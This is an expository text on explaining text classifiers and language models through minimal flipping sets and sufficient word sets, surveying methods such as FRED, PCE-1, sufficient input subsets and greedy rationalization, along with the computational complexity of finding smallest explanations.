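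The medians don't show that LIME-C and SHAP-C can return sets that aren't minimal. Both methods add words until the label changes and never check whether an earlier word has become unnecessary. Testing whether each word can be put back would take little computation for sets of at most 30 words, though as the previous section explained, this test isn't completely reliable when words interact. Ramon and colleagues suggest using LIME or SHAP to set the order in which a search like SEDC tries the words. The search could then continue after the first set and look for smaller ones.

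### Training a network to erase words

Before Ramon and colleagues' comparison, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for minimum flipping sets in neural text classifiers in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Their general method is to erase part of a network's input or internal representation, such as a word, one dimension of a word's vector or a unit inside the network, and measure the effect. To find sets of words, they trained a second network, the policy, with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives.

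The policy goes through a text and decides for each word whether to remove it. The classifier, which stays fixed, then labels what is left. If the policy has removed a set D containing |D| words, the reward is

1/|D| if the label changes, and 0 if it doesn't.

A set of one word therefore gets a reward of 1, and a set of two gets 0.5. The incentive to remove fewer words is weak for long sets, since shrinking a set from 11 words to 10 raises the reward only from 0.091 to 0.1.

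Li and colleagues also wanted the policy to remove whole phrases, so they subtracted a penalty γ from the reward each time the policy switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence. Removing a three-word phrase from the middle of a sentence takes two switches and earns 1/3 − 2γ, while removing two separate words takes four switches and earns 1/2 − 4γ. If γ is greater than 1/12, the phrase earns more even though it has more words, so the policy may learn to remove a readable set instead of a minimum one.

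Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging about 120 words, with classifiers that predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for the rooms, service, value or location. One classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text word by word in both directions, and the other was a memory network, which uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. In the sample reviews they show, the policy for the LSTM had to erase more words than the policy for the memory network, and it sometimes removed passages about the wrong aspect of the hotel. They took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model.

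That conclusion is uncertain, because the policy gets its information about each word from the classifier it is explaining. A longer set might mean that the LSTM relied on more words, or only that its internal representations made the right ones harder for the policy to find. Li and colleagues describe their solution as approximate and illustrate it with four reviews instead of measuring how close the sets come to the minimum. A complete search on short reviews could have distinguished between the two explanations.

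### Estimating many removals from one sample

FRED (Faithful and Robust Explainer for textual Documents) evaluates every set of words using the same altered copies of a document, so considering more sets requires no more classifications. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, generate about 3,000 copies, in which each word has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced. The classifier scores each copy once. To estimate the effect of removing a set of words, FRED takes the average score of all the copies and subtracts the average score of those in which every word in the set has been replaced.

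FRED returns the smallest set for which this difference is at least a chosen fraction of the average score, 15 per cent by default. This isn't necessarily a flipping set. If the average score is 0.90, a drop of 15 per cent leaves it at 0.765, which is still positive with a threshold of 0.5. FRED also averages over texts that are missing about half of the other words, whereas a flipping set has to change the label when the rest of the document is intact.

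Lopardo and colleagues choose the number of copies, n, so that any given set of up to ten words has at least a 95 per cent chance of being missing from at least one copy. A set of ℓ words is missing from any one copy with probability 1/2^ℓ, so this chance is 1 − (1 − 1/2^ℓ)ⁿ, which gives n ≈ 3,000 for ten words. On average, a set of two words is then missing from about 750 copies, but a set of ten from only about three. Averaging three scores gives a poor estimate, so FRED's choice among large sets may depend heavily on chance.

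The replacement step substitutes either a placeholder or a random word of the same part of speech. If the original word expresses a sentiment, the random word has the opposite sentiment, so "great" might become "awful". Lopardo and colleagues prefer opposite sentiment because it shows the original word's impact more clearly. But as in the toy classifier, such a replacement can change a label that deleting the word would not.

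For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED, with exact averages, adds words in order of their contribution and leaves out words with negative weights, which agrees with the sorting argument above. They also analyse a classifier that gives a positive label only if several required words are all present. Removing every occurrence of one required word is enough to change that label, and FRED counts each occurrence separately, so it chooses the required word that occurs least often in the document.

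FRED had mixed results in the experiments with transformers. On restaurant reviews classified by RoBERTa, replacing the words FRED chose with placeholders lowered the score by 0.548 on average, compared with 0.528 for LIME and 0.323 for SHAP, with all three methods removing the same share of the text. FRED took 36 seconds per review, LIME 39 and SHAP 2. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, removing FRED's words lowered the score by only 0.020, although they made up 39 per cent of the text on average. The classifier was very confident about these reviews, so a drop this small would rarely, if ever, change the label. FRED still returns its best set in such cases, and a reader could easily mistake it for a set that accounts for the decision.

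### Searching the prompt of a language model

A generative language model produces text instead of a label, and it can produce different text from the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) extend flipping sets to this case by adding a classifier that labels the output. They run the model several times on the same prompt, classify each output and combine the results into one score, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic outputs. An explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences in the prompt whose removal brings this score below a threshold.

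They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model. The stories were often, but not always, negative. Without "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, so that word explains why the average was negative. But many of the stories were still negative, so removing "horrible" might not have been enough if the question had been why the model sometimes writes very negative stories.

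Goethals and colleagues' algorithm, PCE-1, is closer to complete search than to SEDC. It replaces each element of the prompt in turn with underscores and reports those whose replacement is enough to change the output. It then tests pairs of the remaining elements, then sets of three, and skips any set that contains one already reported. Within each size, it uses the scores from the first round to decide which sets to test first. If the scores were exact, the first set it found would be a minimum set. A prompt is usually short enough for this search to be feasible, but every test requires several runs of a language model, so they stopped after 60 seconds or five explanations.

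The algorithm was tested on LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, two language models with open weights. Explanations for politically right-leaning or toxic output averaged between 1.04 and 1.15 words. Explanations for sentiment, which used whole sentences as elements, averaged 2.16 sentences for LLaMA and 2.22 for OLMo. These averages partly reflect the procedure, which tests single elements first and often stops at or near five explanations, so it may not reach larger sets.

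Random variation in the outputs also biases the search towards short explanations. In the political test, Goethals and colleagues ran each version of a headline ten times and counted a set as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten outputs were right-leaning. Suppose masking a word leaves a 60 per cent chance of right-leaning output. The word shouldn't count as an explanation, but about 17 per cent of the time it will by chance. In a headline with twelve such words, we would expect about two false one-word explanations, and PCE-1 would report them before testing any pairs.

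More runs reduce this error but make the search slower. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs per test because toxic outputs were rare. A prompt that produces toxic text 3 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of producing none in ten runs, but only a 5 per cent chance in 100. A faster safeguard would be to search with ten runs per test and then retest each reported set with a few hundred new runs. The new runs would have to replace the original ten, because the search selected those sets for their low scores in the original runs.

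## Sets of words that are enough to keep the label

Removing all the words in a flipping set changes the label. A set of words can also be enough to keep the label without the others. Which sets qualify depends on whether the label must stay the same only when all the other words are removed, or when any combination of them is removed.

### Two meanings of "enough"

Let W again be the set of distinct words in the document D, and C(D) its label. A set S ⊆ W is keep-only sufficient if

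C(D \ (W \ S)) = C(D).

In other words, the label stays the same when we remove every word outside S. Checking this takes one test. The set S is fully sufficient if

C(D \ T) = C(D) for every T ⊆ W \ S,

so the label stays the same whichever of the other words we remove. For a text with 12 words outside S, that condition covers 4,096 versions of the text. One of them is the version with all 12 words gone, so every fully sufficient set is also keep-only sufficient.

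The toy classifier shows that the reverse is false. "Superb" alone keeps the text positive, so {superb} is keep-only sufficient. But removing "gripping", "warm" and "clever" while keeping "slow" gives a score of 4 − 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, which changes the label, so {superb} is not fully sufficient.

For a linear classifier, we only need to check the worst case, in which every word outside S that supports the label is removed and every word that opposes it stays. In the toy text, "slow" stays, so the words in S must contribute more than 4.5. "Superb" contributes 4, so it needs one other word of praise to exceed 4.5. The other three words of praise contribute only 4 together, which is too little. The minimal fully sufficient sets are therefore {superb, gripping}, {superb, warm} and {superb, clever}.

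The difference matters to anyone who treats an explanation as a rule. "Positive because it contains 'superb'" fits the toy text, but "superb but slow" also contains the word, and its label is negative. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects to explanations of this kind and mentions one that fit both an approved and a declined loan application. Within the range of changes it covers, a fully sufficient set cannot fit two different labels.

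For a document with no flipping set, such as "slow but warm", the minimal fully sufficient set is empty, because no word has to stay.

### Prime implicants and abductive explanations

Full sufficiency comes from logic, where it applies to any kind of feature and any kind of change. Suppose an input has the feature values v₁, …, vₙ and the label c. A set S of features is fully sufficient if

for every allowed input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then C(x) = c.

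In logic, an implicant of an output is a combination of values that guarantees that output. The implicant is prime if dropping any of its values loses the guarantee. A minimal fully sufficient set is thus a prime implicant made up of values that the input has.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) list three names for such a set: PI-explanation, sufficient reason and abductive explanation. They prefer the last. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, and here the observation is the label.

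### Every sufficient set meets every flipping set

Fully sufficient sets and flipping sets determine each other. To state the relation exactly, we need a slightly looser version of the flipping set. Call a set Y ⊆ W contrastive if

C(D \ T) ≠ C(D) for at least one T ⊆ Y.

A set of words is a flipping set if removing all of them changes the label, and contrastive if removing some or all of them does. In the toy text, {superb, slow} is contrastive because removing "superb" alone changes the label, but it is not a flipping set because removing both words leaves the text positive. Being contrastive is a monotone property, meaning that a contrastive set stays contrastive when we add words to it, since we can leave the extra words in the text. The minimal sets are the same under both definitions. If Y is a minimal contrastive set, the removal that changes the label must include all of Y, because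 otherwise a smaller set would be contrastive.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal fully sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the other way round. They built on a theorem that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 about diagnosing faulty systems. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, sketch a direct proof, which for words runs roughly as follows:

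1. S is fully sufficient exactly when W \ S is not contrastive. Both statements say that no removal outside S changes the label.
2. Suppose S is fully sufficient but misses a contrastive set Y. Then Y lies inside W \ S, so W \ S is contrastive by monotonicity, which contradicts step 1. So S hits every contrastive set.
3. Suppose instead that S hits every contrastive set. S shares no word with W \ S, so W \ S is not contrastive, and S is fully sufficient by step 1.

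The fully sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal fully sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Hitting the minimal contrastive sets is enough, because every contrastive set contains a minimal one. Conversely, the contrastive sets are the hitting sets of the fully sufficient sets. The proof is the same with the roles exchanged, because full sufficiency is also monotone.

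In the toy text, the minimal contrastive sets are {superb} and {gripping, warm, clever}. A hitting set must contain "superb" and at least one of the other three words, which gives {superb, gripping}, {superb, warm} and {superb, clever}, the same sets as before. Conversely, a set that hits all three pairs must contain either "superb" or all of "gripping", "warm" and "clever".

The duality also helps a developer check whether a suspicious word can play any part in a decision. Each word in a minimal fully sufficient set is needed to hit at least one minimal flipping set. So a word that belongs to no minimal flipping set, such as "but" or "slow" here, belongs to no minimal fully sufficient set either.

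Contrastive sets are also useful for checking hand-made explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree outputs "skips" for long texts and "reads" for short texts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it outputs "reads" if the user knows the author and "skips" otherwise. Given a short text by a known author in a new thread, they name {short, new} as the only abductive explanation. If it were the only one, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, but it doesn't, because the author is known. The minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}, so there is a second abductive explanation, {short, known author}.

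### Where keep-only sets break the pattern

The toy text's minimal keep-only sets are {superb} and {gripping, warm, clever}. The set {superb} shares no word with the flipping set {gripping, warm, clever}, so keep-only sets need not be hitting sets. A set S is keep-only sufficient exactly when removing all the other words, W \ S, does not change the label. The proof fails at the second step because flipping by deletion is not monotone, meaning that removing more words can undo a label change. Removing "gripping", "warm" and "clever" changes the label, and removing "but" and "slow" as well changes it back.

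The table below compares the minimal sets for the toy text, for the same text without "slow", and for a classifier with the same weights and a constant of −0.5.

| Case | Flipping | Keep-only sufficient | Fully sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy text | {superb}; {gripping, warm, clever} | {superb}; {gripping, warm, clever} | {superb, gripping}; {superb, warm}; {superb, clever} |
| Without "slow" | {superb, gripping}; {superb, warm}; {superb, clever} | {superb}; {gripping, warm, clever} | {superb}; {gripping, warm, clever} |
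| Constant of −0.5 | {superb, gripping, warm}; {superb, gripping, clever} | {superb}; {gripping}; {warm}; {clever} | {superb}; {gripping}; {warm, clever} |

Without "slow", no word opposes the label, so removing more words can only lower the score. This makes flipping monotone, so the two kinds of sufficiency agree. In the first row, the flipping sets and keep-only sets agree only by coincidence. The words contribute 7 in total and the threshold is half of that, so a set reaches the threshold exactly when the remaining words don't.

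It is a mistake to call a flipping set "sufficient" without saying what it is sufficient for, as the last row shows. Removing "superb", "gripping" and "warm" is sufficient to change the label, but keeping all three is more than the positive label requires, since "warm" alone is enough to keep it when every other word is removed. Huang and Marques-Silva avoid the confusion by calling a set that keeps the label "sufficient for the prediction" and a set that flips it "sufficient for changing the prediction".

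### Bounding the size of a sufficient set

The duality can also show that a sufficient set is as small as possible. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) point out that if changing one feature alone can alter the label, every fully sufficient set must contain that feature. If changing two other features together can alter the label, every fully sufficient set must contain at least one of them. The size of a fully sufficient set is therefore at least the number of such single features plus the size of the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every such pair.

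We can apply this to the toy text, letting any word in the vocabulary replace the words outside S. The minimal contrastive sets are the five we found earlier for this operator: {superb}, {gripping, warm}, {gripping, clever}, {gripping, but} and {warm, clever}. A fully sufficient set must contain "superb" and at least one word from each of the four pairs. Covering the pairs takes at least two words, so the set needs at least three. The set {superb, gripping, warm} is fully sufficient, because the text still scores 7 − 3 − 3.5 = 0.5 even if all the other words become "slow".

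The same calculation yields {superb, gripping, clever} and a larger minimal set, {superb, warm, clever, but}. The larger set includes "but" because keeping that word prevents "slow" from replacing it. The set {superb, gripping} is no longer enough. The allowed changes therefore matter as much to sufficient sets as the removal operator does to flipping sets.

Bassan and Katz use two processes to look for the smallest fully sufficient set. One shrinks a fully sufficient set by trying to free one feature at a time, and the other raises a lower bound on the minimum size. If the first reaches a set of seven features and the second a bound of five, the set is at most 7/5 times as large as the minimum, even if the search never finds the minimum. Bassan and Katz applied the method to neural networks that classify images of digits and clothing. Each step requires a proof about every allowed change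 to the free features, so many methods for text use keep-only sets instead.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed one such method. It looks for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets S with f(S) ≥ τ, where f(S) is the classifier's score when it receives only the features in S and τ is a chosen threshold. For text, the mask that takes the place of every other word is the average embedding over the vocabulary. The algorithm works backwards from the full text:

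1. Mask the word whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat with the remaining words until none are left, and record the order.
2. Start with an empty set and restore the words in reverse order, beginning with the one masked last, until the score reaches τ. These words form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text. If what is left still scores at least τ, return to step 1 and look for another subset among the remaining words.

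Carter and colleagues advise against stopping the masking as soon as the score falls below τ, because the score can recover later, and stopping early would then give an unnecessarily large set. The full sweep requires more classifications. A text of 100 words needs 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 for the first subset.

They prove that no single word can be dropped from a subset without its score falling below τ. As with flipping sets, this doesn't guarantee that the subset is minimal when words interact. They also prove that masking all the subsets together lowers the score below τ. If τ is the classifier's decision threshold, the union of the subsets is therefore a flipping set, though not necessarily a minimal one.

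The subsets never overlap, which limits their number but also means that the algorithm misses some sufficient sets. With deletion and a threshold of 0, it finds {superb} in the toy text and then stops, because the remaining text, "gripping warm clever but slow", scores −0.5. It never reports {gripping, warm, clever}, although that set is also keep-only sufficient. If the text didn't contain "slow", the algorithm would find both sets. Carter and colleagues call the collection complete only in the sense that the leftover text as a whole falls short of the threshold, but part of that text may still be enough.

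Their text experiment used beer reviews and an LSTM that predicted the reviewer's rating of the aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a prediction of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and one of at most 0.45 as strongly negative. Most reviews had one or two sufficient subsets. To compare methods, they ranked the words by other importance scores and added them in that order until the prediction reached the threshold.

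| Ranking method | Median share of the text | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word on its own | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Integrated gradients scores a word by adding up the model's sensitivity to it along a path from a neutral input to the real one. A method can evidently rank the first few words well and still need most of the review to reach the threshold. Masking each word on its own gave results close to those of backward selection, which suggests that interactions between words rarely mattered much in these reviews.

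Human annotators marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews, but those sentences were often not enough for the LSTM. For one review with a predicted rating of 0.928, the marked sentences alone gave about 0.62. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which responds to short word patterns, on the same task. Subsets that were sufficient for one network were typically insufficient for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were just "delicious" or "very nice", which could describe the taste as easily as the aroma. Sufficient sets can show differences between models, but this comparison depends on how each model treats a review in which nearly every word has been replaced by an average embedding.

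*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied the same procedure to models of code. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster variant for large images, which uses gradients to mask several pixels at a time. The sets this variant finds are still sufficient but may be larger.

### Greedy rationalization for language models

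A language model that predicts the next word is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest keep-only sufficient set behind each predicted word:

minimise |S| subject to: the most probable next word given only S is the word the model predicts from the full context.

Their algorithm, greedy rationalization, starts with an empty set. At each step it tries every remaining context word and adds the one that most increases the probability of the predicted word. It stops when the predicted word becomes the most probable. In their illustration, the set already contains "dogs" and the predicted word is "bark". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while "hungry" gives 0.13 and "the" gives 0.04, so the algorithm adds "loud". For a sentence about the US Supreme Court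 rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, the algorithm found that GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

Building up a set of words takes less computation than working backwards when the answer is short, because most of the tests involve only a few words. But a word can look useless until another word it works with has been added, which is why Carter and colleagues chose backward selection.

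Ordinary language models are not trained on incomplete contexts. When GPT-2 received only the word "the" in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on texts with randomly missing words, which removed this fault without making predictions from full contexts worse. The resulting sets explain the fine-tuned model, which may use different words from the original model even if both are equally accurate on full texts.

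Vafa and colleagues tested how close the greedy sets came to the minimum size by giving GPT-2 prompts containing a country, an irrelevant sentence and then a request for the country's capital, along with similar prompts for other word pairs. On 40 examples they also ran an exhaustive search to find the minimum. Greedy sets were on average 1.2 times the minimum size, compared with 2.6 times for the best alternative, which ranked words by the model's attention weights. All the greedy sets contained the word that determined the answer, such as the country. Only 43 per cent contained no words from the irrelevant sentence, compared with 13 per cent for the best alternative.

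They also collected human rationales for 107 story passages. One person ranked the words by how informative they were about the passage's last word, and another saw the words one at a time until guessing the last word. Greedy sets averaged 17.9 words, compared with 48.7 for the best alternative, and overlapped most with the human sets. After five words, however, the attention ranking overlapped more with the human choices than the greedy ranking, so much of the greedy method's advantage came from where it stopped adding words.

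A more recent approach trains the classifier to supply its own sufficient set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network trained both to predict the label and to select as few features as possible that are still enough for that prediction. This avoids a separate search for every input, but it cannot explain a classifier that is already trained.

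### Why Shapley values give a different answer

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue that methods that find sufficient sets and methods that compute Shapley values are meant to find different things, though researchers often compare them as if they had the same goal. Their argument uses classifiers simple enough for anyone to see how they work.

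One model gives a review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9, and the minimal set that preserves this score is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" appears about three times as important as "very", although it is not in the minimal set. Both explanations are correct, because "very" and "good" produce the score for this review, while "nice" makes a large difference in many of the shorter versions over which the Shapley value averages. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the minimal set a pointwise explanation and the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation.

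Part of the disagreement comes from requiring the same score instead of the same label. If any score above 0.5 counts as positive, "nice" and "good" are each enough to keep the label, and "very" is unnecessary. The Shapley values for that yes-or-no decision are 0.5 for "nice", 0.5 for "good" and 0 for "very", so they identify the same words as relevant. But they don't show whether the classifier needs both words or just one of them, an ambiguity that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found. The sufficient sets {nice} and {good} show that either word is enough, whereas a single sufficient set {nice, good} would mean that the classifier needs both.

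Sufficient sets can also omit words that affect the score. Another of Camburu and colleagues' classifiers adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste and caps the total at 1. It gives 1 to a review that mentions an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6). The minimal set is {amazing, appearance}, which doesn't show that the smell and the taste cancelled each other out. The keep-only test misses this because it removes both at once. Removing only "good" lowers the score to 0.4, so a fully sufficient set for this score would have to contain "good" as well.

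Removing words can also create a sufficient set that does not reflect the original decision. A third classifier scores only the taste and links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are kept, the nearest aspect is now the taste, so this pair passes the keep-only test, as does the correct pair, "Tastes" and the first "amazing". The Shapley values are more informative here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. Full sufficiency also rejects the false pair, because keeping "smell" and removing the first "amazing" links the second "amazing" to the smell again and leaves the taste without a score.

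## How hard the smallest sets are to find

The search algorithms described so far guarantee a minimum set only if the classifier is of a special kind, such as a linear one with two classes, or if they test every smaller set first. Nobody has found a fast algorithm with the same guarantee for neural networks, and none exists if an assumption that most computer scientists accept is true.

### From P to Sigma-2

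Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether a document has a flipping set of at most k words. Anyone who can find a minimum flipping set can answer this question by counting its words, so if the question is hard, the search is hard too.

P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Testing every subset of n words takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial.

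NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. A flipping set of at most k words is such a proof, because we can check it by removing the words and running the classifier once. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which translates every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm.

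Whether a set of words is fully sufficient is a question in coNP, which means that every "no" has a proof that is easy to check. Here the proof is a list of words outside the set whose removal changes the label, but a "yes" may have no short proof.

Sigma-2, written Σ₂, is the class of questions about whether something exists that passes a test for every possible challenge. An example is whether some set of at most k words preserves the label no matter which of the other words are removed. Σ₂ contains both NP and coNP, and researchers believe it is larger than either.

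### Three kinds of classifier

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of classifier whose features are either present or absent. Its "smallest change" is the fewest features we must add or remove to change the label.

| Classifier | Smallest change | Smallest fully sufficient set | Checking one fully sufficient set |
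|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | P | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptron | P | P | P |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete |

For a perceptron, which is a linear classifier with one threshold, sorting the words by contribution solves both search problems, much as in the optimality proof for SEDC. A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

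The decision diagrams here test one feature at a time and never test the same feature twice on a path. Decision trees are the simplest kind. Suppose a tree labels a text as spam if it contains "free" and either "claim" or both "prize" and "cash". A text with all four words is labelled spam. The tree has three non-spam leaves, which the text would reach by losing {free}, {claim, prize} or {claim, cash}.

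The smallest flipping set is the shortest of these lists, {free}. A program can find it by going through the leaves once. A fully sufficient set has to block every non-spam leaf, so it must contain a word from each list. The smallest such set here is {free, claim}. Finding it is a minimum hitting set problem, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for decision trees.

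### Why "for all" adds a level

For a ReLU network, the smallest fully sufficient set is harder to find than the smallest change because a correct answer is harder to check. Given ten words from a 100-word text, we can check with one test whether they are a flipping set. To check by testing alone that they are fully sufficient, we would need more than 10²⁷ tests, one for each of the 2⁹⁰ combinations of the other 90 words.

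The extra level comes from the change from "there is" to "for all", not from the number of choices. If any replacement is allowed for the words in a flipping set, the question is whether some set of words and some replacements for them change the label. A proof can list both the set and the replacements, so the question stays in NP.

A keep-only sufficient set also takes only one test to check, so methods that use these sets avoid the harder check. Finding the smallest such set is still hard, however. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* proves that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

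### A direct proof for word removal

The smallest-change result allows features to be added as well as removed, but flipping sets allow only removal. We can prove directly that the removal-only problem is hard too.

Take any graph, that is, a set of vertices with edges joining some of the pairs. Let the document contain one word for each vertex, and let xᵤ be 1 if word u is present and 0 if we remove it. The score is

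the sum over all edges (u, v) of max(0, xᵤ + xᵥ − 1),

and the label is positive when the score is above 0. This classifier is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, which has one unit per edge. Each unit outputs 1 if both of its words are present and 0 otherwise, so the score is the number of edges that still have both their words. As long as the graph has an edge, the full text is positive.

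Removing a set of words changes the label exactly when every edge loses at least one of its two words. A set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge is called a vertex cover, so the flipping sets of this document are the vertex covers of the graph. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding minimum flipping sets in networks with one hidden layer would therefore prove that P equals NP.

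A spam filter might score a text by counting how many of five suspicious word pairs it contains: "free" and "prize", "prize" and "claim", "claim" and "cash", "cash" and "offer", and "offer" and "free". A text with all five words scores 5. The pairs form a cycle, so each word belongs to two of them. Removing two words therefore breaks at most four pairs and leaves a score of at least 1, while removing "free", "claim" and "cash" breaks all five. The smallest flipping set has three words, and there are five sets of this size, each of which leaves two words that don't form a pair.

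Barceló and colleagues also use vertex cover in their proof, but they start from an input with no features present. Their network outputs "positive" when at least one end of every edge is present, so the smallest set of features to add is again a minimum vertex cover. This shows that finding the fewest words to add to a text, which a rejected job applicant might want to know, is also hard.

The problem is hard even though flipping is monotone in the pair classifier. A minimal flipping set is easy to find by removing all the words, then restoring each one in turn if the text stays negative. In the order "free", "prize", "claim", "cash", "offer", this takes five tests and yields {prize, cash, offer}. Every minimal set is also a minimum set in a cycle of five, but not in all graphs.

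Suppose the word h forms pairs with a₁, a₂ and a₃, and each aᵢ also forms a pair with another word, bᵢ. The score is 6. Removing h lowers it to 3, more than removing any other word, so SEDC removes h first. It then has to remove one word from each of the other three pairs, so the first set it reports has four words. A smallest set that breaks all six pairs is {a₁, a₂, a₃}, which has three.

### Classifiers without interactions

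The edges in the graph are interactions between words, and a nonlinear classifier without interactions can be much easier to explain. In a generalized additive model, the score is a weighted sum of functions that each take only one feature. These functions can even be neural networks. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that finding the smallest change and finding the smallest fully sufficient set are both in P for any such model if each feature has a fixed number of possible values.

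If a feature only records whether a word is present or absent, we can calculate its function for both values, take the difference as the word's contribution, and sort the words as we would for a linear classifier. This shortcut fails if a feature can take any value in a large range and its function is a neural network or a large set of boosted decision trees, because even finding the worst value of a single feature can then be hard. For such models, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and finding the smallest fully sufficient set is coNP-hard. Both problems remain in P if the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomials.

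### Hitting sets and nearly smallest answers

The pair classifier can be extended to evidence that consists of more than two words. Let A₁, …, Aₘ be sets of words, and give each one a unit that outputs

max(0, number of its words still present − (size of the set − 1)).

The unit outputs 1 if all the words in its set are present and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0, a flipping set must remove at least one word from every Aⱼ. The flipping sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of this collection. The smallest one is hard to find even though the collection is written into the network, whereas in the duality between sufficient sets and flipping sets, the collection to be hit can be exponentially long.

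A fast algorithm might still get close to the minimum. For pairs, we can repeatedly choose an intact pair and remove both of its words. The chosen pairs share no words, and every flipping set needs at least one word from each, so this removes at most twice the minimum number of words. In the spam example, it removes four words instead of three. No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant factor below 2 for all graphs.

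For larger sets of words, we can use a greedy algorithm that always removes the word that breaks the most remaining sets. If k words are enough to break all m sets, then at each step some word breaks at least 1/k of the sets that remain. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ sets are left, which is less than 1 once t reaches k × ln m. With 100 sets and a minimum of five words, the greedy algorithm therefore removes at most 24 words. For any constant c below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of c × ln m of the minimum for all hitting set problems, unless P equals NP.

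The greedy guarantee depends on diminishing returns. A function v that assigns a number to each set of words is submodular if adding a word to a set never increases v by more than adding it to a smaller set would:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(S′ ∪ {i}) − v(S′) whenever S ⊆ S′ and i is not in S′.

A function is supermodular if the inequality goes the other way. The number of broken sets is submodular, because a word that breaks three sets at the start may break only one after other words have been removed. In the earlier example with the synonyms b and c, removing b lowers the score by 0.10 if c is still there and by 0.40 if c has been removed. The guarantee doesn't apply because the gain from removing b increases after c is removed.

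### Networks for which no guarantee is possible

Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for neural networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation to the smallest set, however poor, unless P equals NP. This holds even when each feature has only one possible replacement value, such as zero.

This follows from the earlier result that even deciding whether a flipping set exists can be NP-hard. To prove that result, we can use a construction from Barceló and colleagues that turns any logical formula into a ReLU network, computing "not" as max(0, 1 − x) and "and" as max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). Each word stands for a variable that becomes true when we remove the word, and the label changes exactly when the formula is true. A flipping set then exists only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding this is the satisfiability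 problem, which is NP-complete. An algorithm that always returned a flipping set at most 1,000 times the minimum size, whenever a flipping set existed, would therefore solve satisfiability.

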